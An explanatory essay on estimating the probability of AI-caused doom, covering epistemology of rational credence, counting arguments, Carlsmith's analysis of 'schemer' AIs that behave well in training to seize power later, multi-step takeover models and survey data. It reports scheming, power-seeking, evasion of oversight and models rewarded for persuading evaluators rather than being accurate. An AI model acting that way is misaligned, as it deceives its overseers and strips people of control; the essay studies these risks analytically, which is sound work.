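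The answerer may have meant only that a field's immaturity doesn't make doom less likely. The answerer put "rational" in quotation marks, perhaps because shminux had used it in the title, and in the second half of the sentence claimed only that a low estimate would be "correct". The answerer also allowed 10% for error, which would be hard to explain if accuracy were all that mattered.

That is true, and it answers anyone who argues that extinction is improbable because the science is immature. Immaturity might even increase the danger, if companies build very capable AI systems before anyone has a tested theory of how to control them. But rejecting a bad reason for a low estimate doesn't justify a high one, or the confidence that shminux had questioned.

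### Can facts outside the mind make an estimate rational?

Suppose Ada and Ben are both well informed about AI, but Ada puts the probability of extinction at 5% and Ben puts it at 90%. If "rational" means something like "justified", then whether the actual chance affects how rational they are is part of a long-running philosophical dispute between internalists and externalists about justification.

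Internalists hold that two people who are internally alike have justification for the same beliefs. Some internalists count a person's whole mental life as internal, and others count only what the person can discover by reflection (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification*). Suppose Ben has an exact mental duplicate in a world where the chance of extinction is 5%. The duplicate has the same memories, has apparently read the same papers and also says 90%. If internalism is right, Ben and the duplicate are equally justified, although Ben's estimate may be accurate and the duplicate's is far off. The actual chance therefore can't be what justifies Ben's estimate.

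Externalists deny that justification depends only on what is internal to the believer, but this helps the outcome-based view less than it might seem to, because most of them require more than a match between a belief and the facts. They also require a suitable connection between the two, such as a reliable method. Laurence BonJour tested this idea with the case of Norman, a completely reliable clairvoyant who has no evidence that he has this power or that such a power is possible. One day Norman finds himself believing, correctly, that the President is in New York. BonJour thinks this belief isn't justified, however reliable its source.

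Amia Srinivasan describes a case that supports the opposite view. Nour, a young British woman of Arab descent, has dinner with a friend's family and comes away convinced that the friend's father is racist. She can't point to anything he did that would justify the belief. He is in fact racist, and she has unconsciously picked up on subtle cues. Srinivasan thinks Nour's belief is justified. An AI researcher might similarly have a strong feeling that current systems will escape human control, based on years of small observations that the researcher can't put into words.

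If the researcher's feeling can justify a belief, it does so because the researcher is sensitive to signs of danger, not because doom is in fact likely. A lucky guess at the same number would not be justified. This makes it hard in practice for externalists to judge Ada and Ben, because there is no record of AI extinctions against which to test either one's method. Even if only one method is reliable, it may be impossible to tell which.

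Some externalists distinguish a justification from an excuse. Suppose the chance of extinction is 90%, but all the evidence Ada could find pointed to 5%. They might say that she had an excuse for her estimate and isn't to blame for it, but that the estimate wasn't justified. This is probably the most sympathetic version of the outcome-based view, because its defenders can admit that Ada reasoned responsibly and still call her estimate wrong in an important sense.

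Hamid Vahid (2017), in *Internalism and externalism in epistemology*, writes that externalism can explain why justified beliefs tend to be true but has trouble with the common intuition that someone deceived by a demon is as justified as we are if their experiences are exactly like ours. Internalists and externalists have both made large compromises, and some philosophers are now considering whether there is more than one kind of justification. shminux, who used "rationally" to mean a person's best Bayesian estimate, seems to have wanted the kind that people can assess from their own point of view.

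### Could 5% and 90% both be rational?

Even if we set aside the actual chance of extinction, it is unclear whether Ada and Ben can both be rational. They might be, for instance, if they have different evidence. Ben may have spent years inside AI companies, while Ada has studied how governments controlled earlier technologies. Each estimate could then fit that person's evidence, and they would have a good reason to share what they know.

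The case is harder if Ada and Ben have compared notes and still disagree. According to the uniqueness thesis, a given body of evidence allows only one rational attitude toward any claim, so at most one of them is rational. Both could be irrational, if the evidence actually supported 30%. Philosophy is full of disputes over shared evidence, and *Epistemic Permissiveness and the Problem of Philosophical Disagreement* (Walker, 2022) draws the uncomfortable conclusion that, if uniqueness is true, at least one side in each dispute has responded less than rationally.

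Permissivists deny uniqueness and think that the same evidence can sometimes support more than one rational response. Miriam Schoenfield defends this view in *Permission to Believe* (2014), using Gideon Rosen's example of paleontologists who disagree about what killed the dinosaurs, apparently without any of them being irrational. A defender of uniqueness could reply, following a suggestion by Alvin Goldman, that people rarely share all their evidence, because each has had different experiences. Schoenfield doubts that this explains every case, because what paleontologists know about dinosaurs comes mostly from books and papers they can all read and depends little on their personal experiences.

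Schoenfield also asks what could make exactly one response rational. If uniqueness is true and you see one black raven after another, there must be some exact number, perhaps 28, at which it first becomes rational to believe that all ravens are black. It is hard to believe that anyone could recognize this number just by being rational. Carnap tried to find principles that would settle such questions, but Schoenfield thinks he failed. She thinks people can reasonably have different epistemic standards, which determine how they respond to evidence. For a Bayesian, these standards include prior probabilities.

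Ada and Ben would need very different standards. Ada's odds of extinction are 1:19 and Ben's are 9:1, so his are 171 times as high. If they agree on every likelihood ratio, their prior odds must have differed by the same factor. For example, if the evidence so far has multiplied the odds of extinction by five, Ada began at about 1% and Ben at about 64%. Someone could easily think that reasonable people may start at either 10% or 20% but deny that they may start this far apart.

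Differences of this size make permissivism harder to accept. Roger White, a prominent defender of uniqueness, argued in 2005 against "extreme permissivism", the view that the same total evidence can make it rational either to believe a claim or to believe that it is false. One worry is that rational beliefs would then be arbitrary. If Ben admits that 5% would be equally rational on his evidence, he seems to have no reason to stay at 90%. Schoenfield answers that Ben thinks following his own standards is likely to lead him to the truth, so he expects that switching to 5% would make him less accurate.

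Simpson (2017), in *Permissivism and the Arbitrariness Objection*, argues that this appeal to standards doesn't solve the problem. Perhaps the problem remains because Ben accepts that Ada's standards are reasonable too, so he seems to need some reason to trust his own more. *On “Epistemic Permissiveness”*, however, reconstructs White's arguments and concludes that they fail. More recent objections concern the role of rationality in deciding whom to trust, and *Permissive metaepistemology* develops two versions of permissivism to meet them.

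Even if permissivism is true and both estimates are rational, they can't both be accurate. Ada is far off if the chance is 90%, and Ben is far off if it is 5%. An outsider who learns only that both reasoned well from the same evidence doesn't know whose estimate is more accurate.

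## Can we find the fraction by counting outcomes?

A counting argument infers that an outcome is likely because there are more ways for it to happen than not. The answerer in *How can one rationally have very high or very low probabilities* gave an extreme example, while calling it "kind of a strawman / oversimplification". It has three steps:

1. If you are maximally uncertain about the future, you should expect the atoms in the solar system to end up in a random arrangement.
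2. Almost none of the possible arrangements have any value to humans.
3. So you should be almost certain of doom.

The second step is true, because living people need atoms in very particular places. The conclusion also follows from the first two steps. If the argument worked, shminux would be wrong, and ignorance about AI would be a reason for an extreme estimate instead of a moderate one.

A new deck of cards illustrates the problem with the first step. The cards can be in about 8 × 10^67 orders, only one of which is the factory order. Someone who thought every order equally likely would be almost certain that a new deck wasn't in factory order, and would nearly always be wrong, because the factory doesn't stack cards at random. Physics doesn't arrange atoms at random either. On any day in history, someone using the random-atoms argument would have been nearly certain that everyone would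 be dead by the next morning. They would have been wrong because each day's solar system develops out of the previous day's, which had people in it.

The argument also gives the same result whether or not anyone builds AI, so it can't be a reason to fear AI in particular. We would also need to explain why AI would rearrange the solar system and why the new arrangement wouldn't suit us. One common explanation is that a very powerful AI would arrange matter to serve its own goals, and that few possible goals leave room for humans. Counting goals instead of arrangements of atoms makes the argument harder to dismiss.

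### Yudkowsky's version

The answerer also referred readers to the end of Yudkowsky's 2023 interview on the Lunar Society podcast. Yudkowsky said there that his pessimism comes from finding faults in other people's more specific theories of how AI will develop and rejecting them, not from a grand theory of his own. This leaves him with a maximum entropy distribution, which spreads probability as evenly as possible over some set of possibilities. He thinks nearly all of that probability falls on futures that are terrible for us.

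When the interviewer suggested that uncertainty should leave some hope, Yudkowsky compared this to giving yourself a 50% chance of winning the lottery because you will either win or not. He thinks it is the same mistake to give AI a 50% chance of turning out well because it will turn out either well or badly. He also rejected counting one good outcome and two bad ones and concluding that the chance of a good outcome is a third. In his view, the probability depends on which set of possibilities you spread your uncertainty over, and there is no easy way to choose that set.

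He is right that 50% isn't a neutral starting point. But his own estimate also depends on which possibilities he counts, and he needs a reason for counting those. In a lottery, the reason is that the draw is fair, but nobody designed the future of AI to give every arrangement of matter the same chance.

The interviewer also asked what Yudkowsky's view predicted would happen before the catastrophe. He imagined someone with a new theory of economics who predicts that civilization will collapse in one of many ways but can't predict anything that will happen earlier. Yudkowsky answered that it can be much easier to predict where a process ends than how it gets there. This is sometimes true. Nobody can predict the path of every molecule in an ice cube on a warm day, but anyone can predict that the ice will melt, although that prediction is based on having seen ice melt many times.

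### The principle of indifference

All these arguments treat possibilities as equally likely by default, as the principle of indifference recommends. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen's cube factory is a well-known problem for the principle. The factory makes cubes with sides of up to 2 centimeters, and you know nothing else about it. How likely is the next cube to have sides of at most 1 centimeter?

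| What we spread probability evenly over | Full range | Range for the smaller cubes | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a side | 0 to 2 cm | 0 to 1 cm | 1/2 |
| Area of a face | 0 to 4 cm² | 0 to 1 cm² | 1/4 |
| Volume | 0 to 8 cm³ | 0 to 1 cm³ | 1/8 |

The three rows describe the same cubes, because a cube has sides of at most 1 centimeter whenever its volume is at most 1 cubic centimeter. You know as little about the volume as about the length, so the principle supports all three answers, and at most one of them can be right.

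Lists of futures have the same problem, as the earlier list of three doom endings and one survival ending showed. Without learning anything about AI, someone could divide survival into nine endings, according to which of nine countries leads the world afterwards, and the fraction that ends in doom would fall from 3 in 4 to 3 in 12. A pessimist who had learned nothing new either could then divide each doom ending into twelve, according to the month in which it happens, and the fraction would rise to 36 in 45, or 80%.

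In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), the AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reject the principle altogether. They argue that its success with coins and dice proves little, because people make coins and dice to be fair. The principle fails even for a die if we count every angle at which it could come to rest, because a die almost never ends up balanced on a corner.

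The philosopher Michael Huemer defends a more limited version of the principle, which applies only to the more fundamental of two quantities, the one that explains the other. If a worker at the cube factory sets the length of the sides with a dial, the length explains the volume, and we should spread our uncertainty over lengths. If a machine instead pours out some amount of metal and then shapes it into a cube, the volume explains the length, and we should spread our uncertainty over volumes. So we need to know something about how the factory works before we can use the rule. Huemer's version also doesn't support counting the endings of human history, because endings are the effects of what came before them. It makes more sense to count possible causes, and an AI's goals are an obvious candidate.

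### Counting an AI's possible goals

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) asks in *Scheming AIs* whether ordinary training could produce a schemer, his term for an AI that behaves well only to gain power later. Developers train neural networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which adjusts the numbers inside a network in many small steps so that the network earns more reward.

If developers reward an AI for collecting gold coins, an AI that isn't scheming will earn a high reward only if it wants something fairly specific, such as gold coins, something that nearly always comes with them, or the reward itself. A schemer could want almost anything in the long run, such as paperclips, staples or happiness, and would still collect coins during training if it thought this would help it gain power later. More goals are therefore compatible with scheming than with earning a high reward without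 scheming. On the counting argument, this means we should expect training to produce a schemer, other things being equal.

Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and doesn't rely on it. It would work if SGD were equally likely to produce each of the high-scoring models, but the models differ in ways that could affect which one SGD produces. He compares the argument to saying that nobody will ever build a working car because almost no arrangement of car parts is a working car.

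Carlsmith also gives an example in which there are 2^100 schemer-like goals, or about 1 followed by 30 zeros, for every other goal. If each step of training can halve the remaining possibilities, 100 steps are enough to cancel that advantage. A very large training run might have more than a million steps, according to a rough figure he got from a friend. He made up the ratio, but the example shows how quickly selection can overcome even an enormous difference in numbers.

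The comparison with cars doesn't show that training will select against schemers. Car makers can see when a car doesn't start, but a successful schemer scores as well as an honest AI. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that a system that wanted to disempower humanity would be unlikely to help itself by revealing its plans. Training could still favor honesty for other reasons. For example, a schemer has to keep working out when to behave well, and this extra reasoning may put it at a disadvantage.

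Carlsmith gives more weight to what he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be "lots of ways" for a model to end up a schemer and still earn a high reward, so scheming deserves substantial probability unless we have a strong reason to expect something else. He admits that this is informal and unprincipled. In a later version of his example, a man called Bob goes out to eat in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. Counting restaurants makes it about 91% likely that Bob ate Chinese food, while counting cuisines makes it 33% likely. If we know nothing about Bob's tastes, a probability between the two seems sensible, but it is unclear where.

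Even if most goals did lead to scheming, we would not know what fraction of futures end in extinction. A schemer might fail, or decide that seizing power isn't worth the risk. Carlsmith notes that many people would benefit from a billion dollars, but few try to start a billion-dollar company, because trying is costly and might not work. According to *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, informal arguments about misaligned goals have mostly failed to convince opponents, so a growing number of theorists have tried to prove mathematically that AI agents will seek power.

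### The parody about overfitting

Belrose and Pope answered Carlsmith with a parody of his argument. A neural network overfits when it does well on the examples used in training but badly on new ones. There are far more ways to get new examples wrong than right, so by the same reasoning we should expect training to produce networks that overfit.

The example in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* is a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000 × 10,000 = 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers. A function gives one answer to each problem, so the number of possible functions is

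19,999^100,000,000

The researchers trained the network on only 992 problems. This leaves the other 99,999,008 answers open, so the number of functions that fit all the training problems is

19,999^99,999,008

This number has more than 430 million digits. The share of these functions that also get more than half of the new problems right is so small that standard mathematical software couldn't calculate it. Networks trained this way do learn to add, even though a strict count implies that the network was practically certain to fail on new problems.

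Neural networks can fit their training examples without generalizing to new ones. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks to do well on the training examples and no better than chance on new ones. These networks were often very similar to the good ones that ordinary training finds. In one experiment, ordinary training reached 98.5% accuracy on new examples, although it passed close to many networks that scored below 53%.

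Belrose and Pope conclude that we should give spontaneous scheming a very low probability, "perhaps 0.1% or less". They think the hazy argument fails too, because there are also many ways to overfit.

The parody is a good reason not to infer what SGD will produce from the number of possible functions. It gives much less support to the figure of 0.1%, because an argument can fail even if its conclusion is true. Belrose and Pope have other reasons for their low figure, but they present them only briefly, even though the figure depends on them. For example, they point out that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes a little, whereas a schemer would have to change its behavior dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could escape.

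Some of the essay's readers replied that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. SGD adjusts a network's internal numbers, or parameters, and many different settings of these can produce the same function. Simpler functions have more settings, so counting settings might correctly predict that networks generalize. But to predict scheming, we would need to know whether more settings produce schemers or honest models, and nobody knows how to work this out for an advanced AI.

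One reader also wondered what counting adds once some possibilities weigh more than others. If you flip a biased coin 1,000 times and get 600 heads, almost all possible guesses about its bias are badly wrong, but you can still be very confident that its chance of heads is close to 60%.

### Carlsmith's reply

Carlsmith replied that people learned how well neural networks generalize only by training them, and that this doesn't make it unreasonable to have expected otherwise. Suppose we learn that Bob also went out last week, in a city with 1,000 movie theaters, 100 golf courses and one escape room, and that he played golf. Counting venues would have misled us about his afternoon, but it isn't clear that this should change our guess much about which restaurant he went to.

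This is a better defense of the hazy argument than of the strict one. If the strict argument implied a one in a million chance that networks would generalize, and the hazy argument implied an even chance, then the actual result, that they do generalize, was 500,000 times as probable on the hazy argument. The result therefore counts heavily against strict counting as a guide to what training produces, but hardly at all against hazy counting. However, the hazy argument survives mainly because it implies so little, and it can't support a probability of doom close to 100%.

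The success of neural networks could also be evidence against scheming, if whatever makes networks generalize also makes them honest. Carlsmith asks what this shared cause would be. Behaving similarly on old and new examples isn't enough, because a schemer pursues the same hidden goal on both. The cause might be that SGD favors simplicity, but a schemer can have a very simple goal.

He agrees that direct evidence about what SGD favors could quickly outweigh a count. If we leave out the Indian restaurant, a strict count gives odds of 10 to 1 that Bob chose Chinese food over Mexican. Then a friend tells us that Bob had been craving tacos all day. If that craving is 50 times as probable if he chose Mexican food as if he chose Chinese, the odds become 1 to 5, so he probably chose Mexican despite the count.

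Carlsmith also challenged Belrose and Pope to say what should replace the principle of indifference. If one of a town's 1,000 residents is a murderer, it seems sensible to start by giving each resident a roughly 1 in 1,000 probability of being the murderer, even though nobody chose the murderer by drawing lots. It is hard to explain why this is sensible if we reject every form of the principle.

Part of the disagreement is about what goals are. If an AI's goals explain its behavior, then Huemer's version of the principle might let us count goals, though not behaviors. Belrose and Pope think that talk of goals only summarizes patterns of behavior. When a frog snaps at a fly, there may be no fact about whether it is aiming at a fly or at a small black dot. Carlsmith replies that goals clearly explain some human behavior, such as buying a plane ticket to New York because you want to go there.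 Advanced AI systems might plan in the same way, but it wouldn't follow that training is equally likely to give them any of the possible goals.

### How training shapes goals

Researchers can learn what training does by running experiments, without counting goals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes one in which AI systems received feedback on their answers. The systems got better at persuading human evaluators, but their answers were no more accurate. In another, researchers trained an agent in a game where a coin was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

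One reader of Belrose and Pope's essay pointed out that the second problem was easy to fix. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels was enough to make the agent look for the coin. A huge number of strange goals would have fit those levels equally well, so counting goals would not have predicted this. But another reader argued that the fix might not work on a schemer, which would collect the coins wherever they were, whatever it secretly wanted. The agent in the game was too simple to scheme, so the fix's success there is weak evidence about AI systems that could.

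*Counting Arguments and AI* (SE Gyges, 2026) compares counting arguments for doom with a creationist argument against evolution. Creationists calculate that a working protein is astronomically unlikely to form by chance. But evolution modifies proteins that already work and keeps the useful changes, rather than assembling proteins from scratch. For instance, the proteins that let us see red and green are about 96% similar, so one can evolve from the other fairly easily.

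Gyges thinks that AI developers also start from existing systems and an enormous amount of human writing. They don't pick at random from the minds we could describe in a trillion bits, which Yudkowsky has emphasized could number up to 2^1,000,000,000,000. The closest thing to a random pick would be an untrained network, which produces only noise or nothing at all.

Gyges is right that we can learn little about what developers will build from the size of this space. But a search that proceeds in small steps can also have terrible results. Natural selection produced the malaria parasite as well as the human eye. Gyges accepts that careless developers could cause doom, and objects mainly to the claim that it is inevitable.

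In a LessWrong discussion in May 2026, a defender of counting argued that even if we don't know which process will determine an AI's goals, almost any process would give human-friendly goals a tiny share of the probability unless someone built in a lot of specific information. An opponent replied that this was a counting argument about counting arguments. To say that "almost any" process has this result, we need a way to weigh processes against each other, and choosing those weights raises the same problem. The opponent added that only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences for an organism as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but evolution has produced plenty of intelligent animals with legs.

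The defender was probably right that an AI is unlikely to care about people by pure accident. But training puts a lot of specific information about people into AI systems. The experiment with the evaluators suggests that developers can still end up rewarding the wrong thing. So it is more useful to ask which goals that information leads to than to count the possible goals.

### The airliner and the ship

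Another commenter in *How can one rationally have very high or very low probabilities* compared humanity to the pilot of an airliner who has lost control of everything except the engine throttle. Without a good theory of how to steer by throttle alone, the pilot can't predict how long the flight will last or where it will end. But the pilot knows that the plane will stop somewhere, and that only a small fraction of the possible ways of stopping are good.

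This is a strong reply to shminux because it shows that someone can be confident about the outcome without a theory of the details. It also works better than the random-atoms argument because we know a lot about airplanes. They can't stay in the air once their fuel runs out, they hit the ground at high speed, and runways cover very little of the ground. Nothing pulls an uncontrolled plane toward a runway, so it's reasonable to treat the other places it could come down as at least about as likely.

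One person asked how the commenter had determined that we were probably in such a plane. Another pointed out that if you can't steer a ship, "you end up bobbing harmlessly". Harbors cover an even smaller share of the ocean than runways do of the land, but a drifting ship can survive in most places, at least for a while. So we need to know how bad the other outcomes are, as well as how few are the ones we were aiming for.

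Both analogies assume an answer to this. AI is like the airliner if powerful systems keep acting on the world after people lose control of them and destroy what people need to live. It is more like the ship if systems that go wrong mostly stop working or do something useless. It could also be like a ship in a storm near rocks. We can't tell which comparison is best by counting places to stop, because the count is similar in all three.

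### When counting works

Counting works when we know something about the process that makes the possibilities about equally likely. A thorough shuffle does this for a deck of cards, although the same count was useless for a new deck. Counting can also work when the possibilities are not equally likely, as long as we can limit how unequal they are. Suppose there are N ways for one outcome to happen and M ways for another, and no way of reaching the second is more than k times as likely as any way of reaching the first. Then

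odds of the first outcome against the second ≥ N / (k × M)

If we knew that Bob was at most three times as likely to choose any particular Mexican restaurant as any particular Chinese one, the odds that he ate Chinese food instead of Mexican would be at least 1,000 to 300, or about 77%. But if he could be 20 times as likely to choose a Mexican one, the odds could be as low as 1 to 2, and he might well have eaten Mexican food.

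For the airliner, k is small, because an uncontrolled plane has no tendency to find runways. For AI, nobody knows how large k is. In Carlsmith's example, 100 steps of training could make an honest goal 2^100 times as likely as a schemer-like one, which would cancel the whole count. Real training might favor honest goals by much more, or it might favor schemers. After training, people can also change which futures are likely by testing a system, restricting it or deciding not to release it. To estimate these effects, we would have to examine how events could unfold step by step.

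## Can we estimate the fraction by modelling how events could unfold?

To estimate a probability step by step, we choose a series of events that would lead to the outcome, give each one a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply. For three events, the rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Suppose there is a 50% chance that companies build an AI capable of taking over the world, a 40% chance that such an AI would try, and a 30% chance that it would succeed if it tried. The probability of a takeover is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3, or 6%.

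Unlike counting futures, this method can give different futures different weights and account for what laboratories and governments do along the way. But the weights come from the modeller's judgment, so the result is the modeller's own credence, broken into parts that other people can dispute separately.

The result also depends heavily on whether the model lists the conditions for doom or for survival. Suppose doom requires six things to happen, each 80% likely given the earlier ones. The probability of doom is then 0.8^6, or 26%. If survival is what requires six such things, the probability of survival is 26% and the probability of doom is 74%. Each 80% might sound reasonable on its own, and we can't use the arithmetic to choose between the two lists.

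But the two lists describe different situations, and nobody can consistently accept both. Doom is conjunctive in the first, where every step has to happen, and disjunctive in the second, where any one of six failures is enough. The pessimists in shminux's sketch, who saw many separate ways to die, had the second situation in mind. The AI-risk researcher Nate Soares has also argued that ruin is disjunctive, because several things have to go right for humanity to avoid it. To choose between the lists, we need to know what happens when things go partly wrong, which was also the difference between the airliner and the ship.

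### Six steps to a catastrophe

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) models catastrophes by 2070 in which AI systems permanently take power from humanity. In the model, six premises must all be true for such a catastrophe to happen. People could survive it, so the result isn't a probability of extinction.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability given the earlier premises | Product so far |
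|---|---|---|
| It is possible and affordable to build AI systems that make plans, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as research or strategy | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
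| Some of these systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The third and fifth premises lower the total most. Carlsmith expected it to be very hard to build an AI that would not seek power under any circumstances. He was much less sure how hard it would be to build one that behaved well in the circumstances it would actually meet, since developers would test it and could limit its abilities. On the fifth, he pointed out that $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from the end of human control. He thought people might respond to early accidents with recalls, laws or international bans.

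Carlsmith asked readers not to rely much on the numbers. When he put in low and high values for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also had more general doubts, because detailed pictures of the future like this one usually turn out to be wrong and because most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

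In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. He didn't say in the note which premises had changed, but raising each of the first five by ten percentage points would bring the total to 12%. Someone could easily make five changes of that size after a year of news about AI without feeling that they had changed their mind about anything important.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

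Yudkowsky has criticized arguments of this kind as a "multiple-stage fallacy". Carlsmith cites the criticism and lists three ways a long chain of premises could mislead people.

People are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so the product of the probabilities falls as premises are added. Someone who never goes above 80% will get at most 51% with three premises, 26% with six and 7% with twelve, even if all three lists describe the same events.

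People may also fail to imagine what the world would be like if the earlier premises were true. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three safeguards all fail. You think AI companies are equally likely to be careless, in which case each safeguard has a 90% chance of failing, or careful, in which case each has a 10% chance. The first safeguard therefore has a 50% chance of failing. If it fails, the companies are probably careless, so the second is 82% likely to fail. If that fails too, the third is 89% likely to fail. The chance that all three fail is 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.89, or about 36.5%. Someone who kept using 50% for each safeguard would get 12.5%, about a third of the correct figure.

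Finally, the conclusion can be true even if a premise is false. For example, someone might build a dangerous AI out of scientific curiosity even without a strong incentive. Carlsmith accepts this and regards his total as a lower bound on the probability of the catastrophes he had in mind. He would have added perhaps one or two percentage points for the cases his premises leave out.

His main reply is that people who use fewer premises, or none, can make the opposite mistake. Someone who judges that "AI will probably take over" may not notice how many separate things would all have to happen. Bias in one method also doesn't show that another is better, and some events really do depend on many conditions.

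Carlsmith tried to check his estimate by rewording the argument. In a version with three premises, he gave probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. He also stated the premises positively, as reasons why humanity would be fine, and got about a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. These checks are weak evidence, because he deliberately kept his numbers consistent and, as he says, had got used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. Giving each version to people who had never seen the others would be more informative.

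The multiple-stage fallacy is therefore a good reason to distrust a low total produced by multiplying many middling probabilities, but not a reason to think the true figure is high. Someone who rejects Carlsmith's 5% for this reason still has to say which premises deserve higher probabilities, and why.

### Starting from survival

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, ask how humanity could survive instead of how AI could destroy it. They think there are four main ways:

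- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make AI extremely powerful.
- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI systems exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people reliably detect and disable any system that wants to destroy humanity.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four routes fail. The probability of doom is therefore the probability that the first fails, times the probability that the second fails given that the first did, and so on. Cappelen and colleagues imagine five people, and the table shows the probability each person gives to each route succeeding if the earlier routes have failed.

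| | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| **Humanity is destroyed** | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's probability of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, although they differ by a factor of only nine on each route. (The paper describes this as the ratio between their chances of survival, but those differ only by a factor of about three.)

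The model starts from survival but has the same form as Carlsmith's, because doom still requires several things to happen together. However, people have to answer a different question. Someone who finds a story about AI takeover far-fetched may find it equally hard to tell a convincing story about a worldwide ban that lasts for thousands of years. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, a published reply to the paper, describes this as a reversal of the usual starting assumption. People debating AI normally assume that humanity will survive and ask what could go wrong, whereas here they assume that powerful AI will destroy humanity and ask what could save it. If the two approaches lead a person to different numbers, at least one is wrong, and the arithmetic doesn't show which.

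Cappelen and colleagues raise difficulties for each route. AI may help improve AI, which makes a technical plateau less likely. A ban would need agreement among rivals who each have a strong interest in continuing. Powerful AI systems may come into conflict with people over resources, or because people try to control them. Oversight depends on people and switches that can fail, and new abilities may sometimes arrive before the methods for controlling them. They conclude that the probability of doom is at least about 5%, and that anyone who rules out a significant risk must be unreasonably confident in these routes.

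That conclusion depends on fairly small differences in the probabilities. Giving each route a 50% chance of working makes the total risk 6.25%, but giving each one 60% makes it 2.6%. Someone can therefore think that each route is only slightly more likely than not to work, given that the others fail, and still end up below 5%. If 50% is a "moderate" view, 60% seems reasonable too. Adding a fifth route, which the paper allows, would also lower the total.

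However, these figures cover a few thousand years, whereas Carlsmith's stop at 2070, and small risks add up over such a long time. A 0.1% yearly risk of destruction would total about 5% after 50 years and about 95% after 3,000. Cappelen and colleagues rely on the same point in responding to critics, writing that over thousands of years even conflicts between countries carry a serious risk of extinction-level catastrophes. The paper also counts humanity as "destroyed" if people survive but can no longer make meaningful choices. So neither the 6.25% nor the 65.6% is comparable with an estimate of extinction this century.

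### More than one path to doom

A model can also combine the two structures. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, use four probabilities:

- p₁ is the probability that transformative AI arrives within some period, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people.
- p₂ is the probability that it takes over the most important decisions, if it arrives.
- p₃ is the probability that its goals conflict with human flourishing, if it takes over.
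- p₄ is the probability that it fails to correct its goals when they later turn out to be harmful, if they were good at first.

There are two paths to doom, which here means extinction or permanent disempowerment. The AI may have bad goals from the beginning, or it may begin with good goals that later become harmful and that it won't correct. No future can follow both paths, so we can add their probabilities:

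p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If all four probabilities are 50%, the first path contributes 12.5% and the second 6.25%, for a total of about 19%. A model that left out the second path would understate the risk by a third.

Very different beliefs can produce similar totals:

| View | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | p(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds on everything | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 19% |
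| Transformative AI is certain, but people will probably stay in control | 100% | 30% | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Transformative AI is certain and will probably take over, but will probably have good goals | 100% | 80% | 10% | 10% | 15% |

Three people with these views would report about the same p(doom) but disagree about almost everything that leads to it. The second would worry most about keeping control of AI, while the third expects people to lose control.

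Growiec and Prettner give nine such scenarios, with totals from 0.01% to 95%. They chose the four probabilities to match the published estimates of well-known people, and they warn readers not to attribute the individual values to those people. The scenarios are useful for showing what someone might have to believe to hold a given p(doom). But they are not evidence for any of the totals, because Growiec and Prettner started with the totals and worked backwards. Anyone can do the same with their own p(doom), perhaps without noticing, by adjusting the probabilities until their product matches the number they started with.

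### "Dissolving" AI risk

These calculations all use a single number for each step. The forum user Froolow, whose background is in health economics, argued in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that this hides how unsure people are about what the numbers should be. The essay was an entry in a competition run by the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund. The fund put the probability of catastrophe at 15% if someone invents artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do what people can across a wide range of tasks. It gave 3% as an example of an estimate low enough to change its plans substantially.

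Froolow asked 42 people interested in AI risk about a version of Carlsmith's model that assumes AGI will be invented. Fourteen of them described themselves as at least marginally expert.

| Step, given the earlier ones | Average of all 42 | Average of the 14 experts |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned AGI is much harder to build than misaligned AGI that looks attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
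| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI gets the chance to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| It goes on to permanently disempower nearly everyone | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| **Product of the averages** | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| **Average answer when asked for the total directly** | 23.2% | 39.1% |

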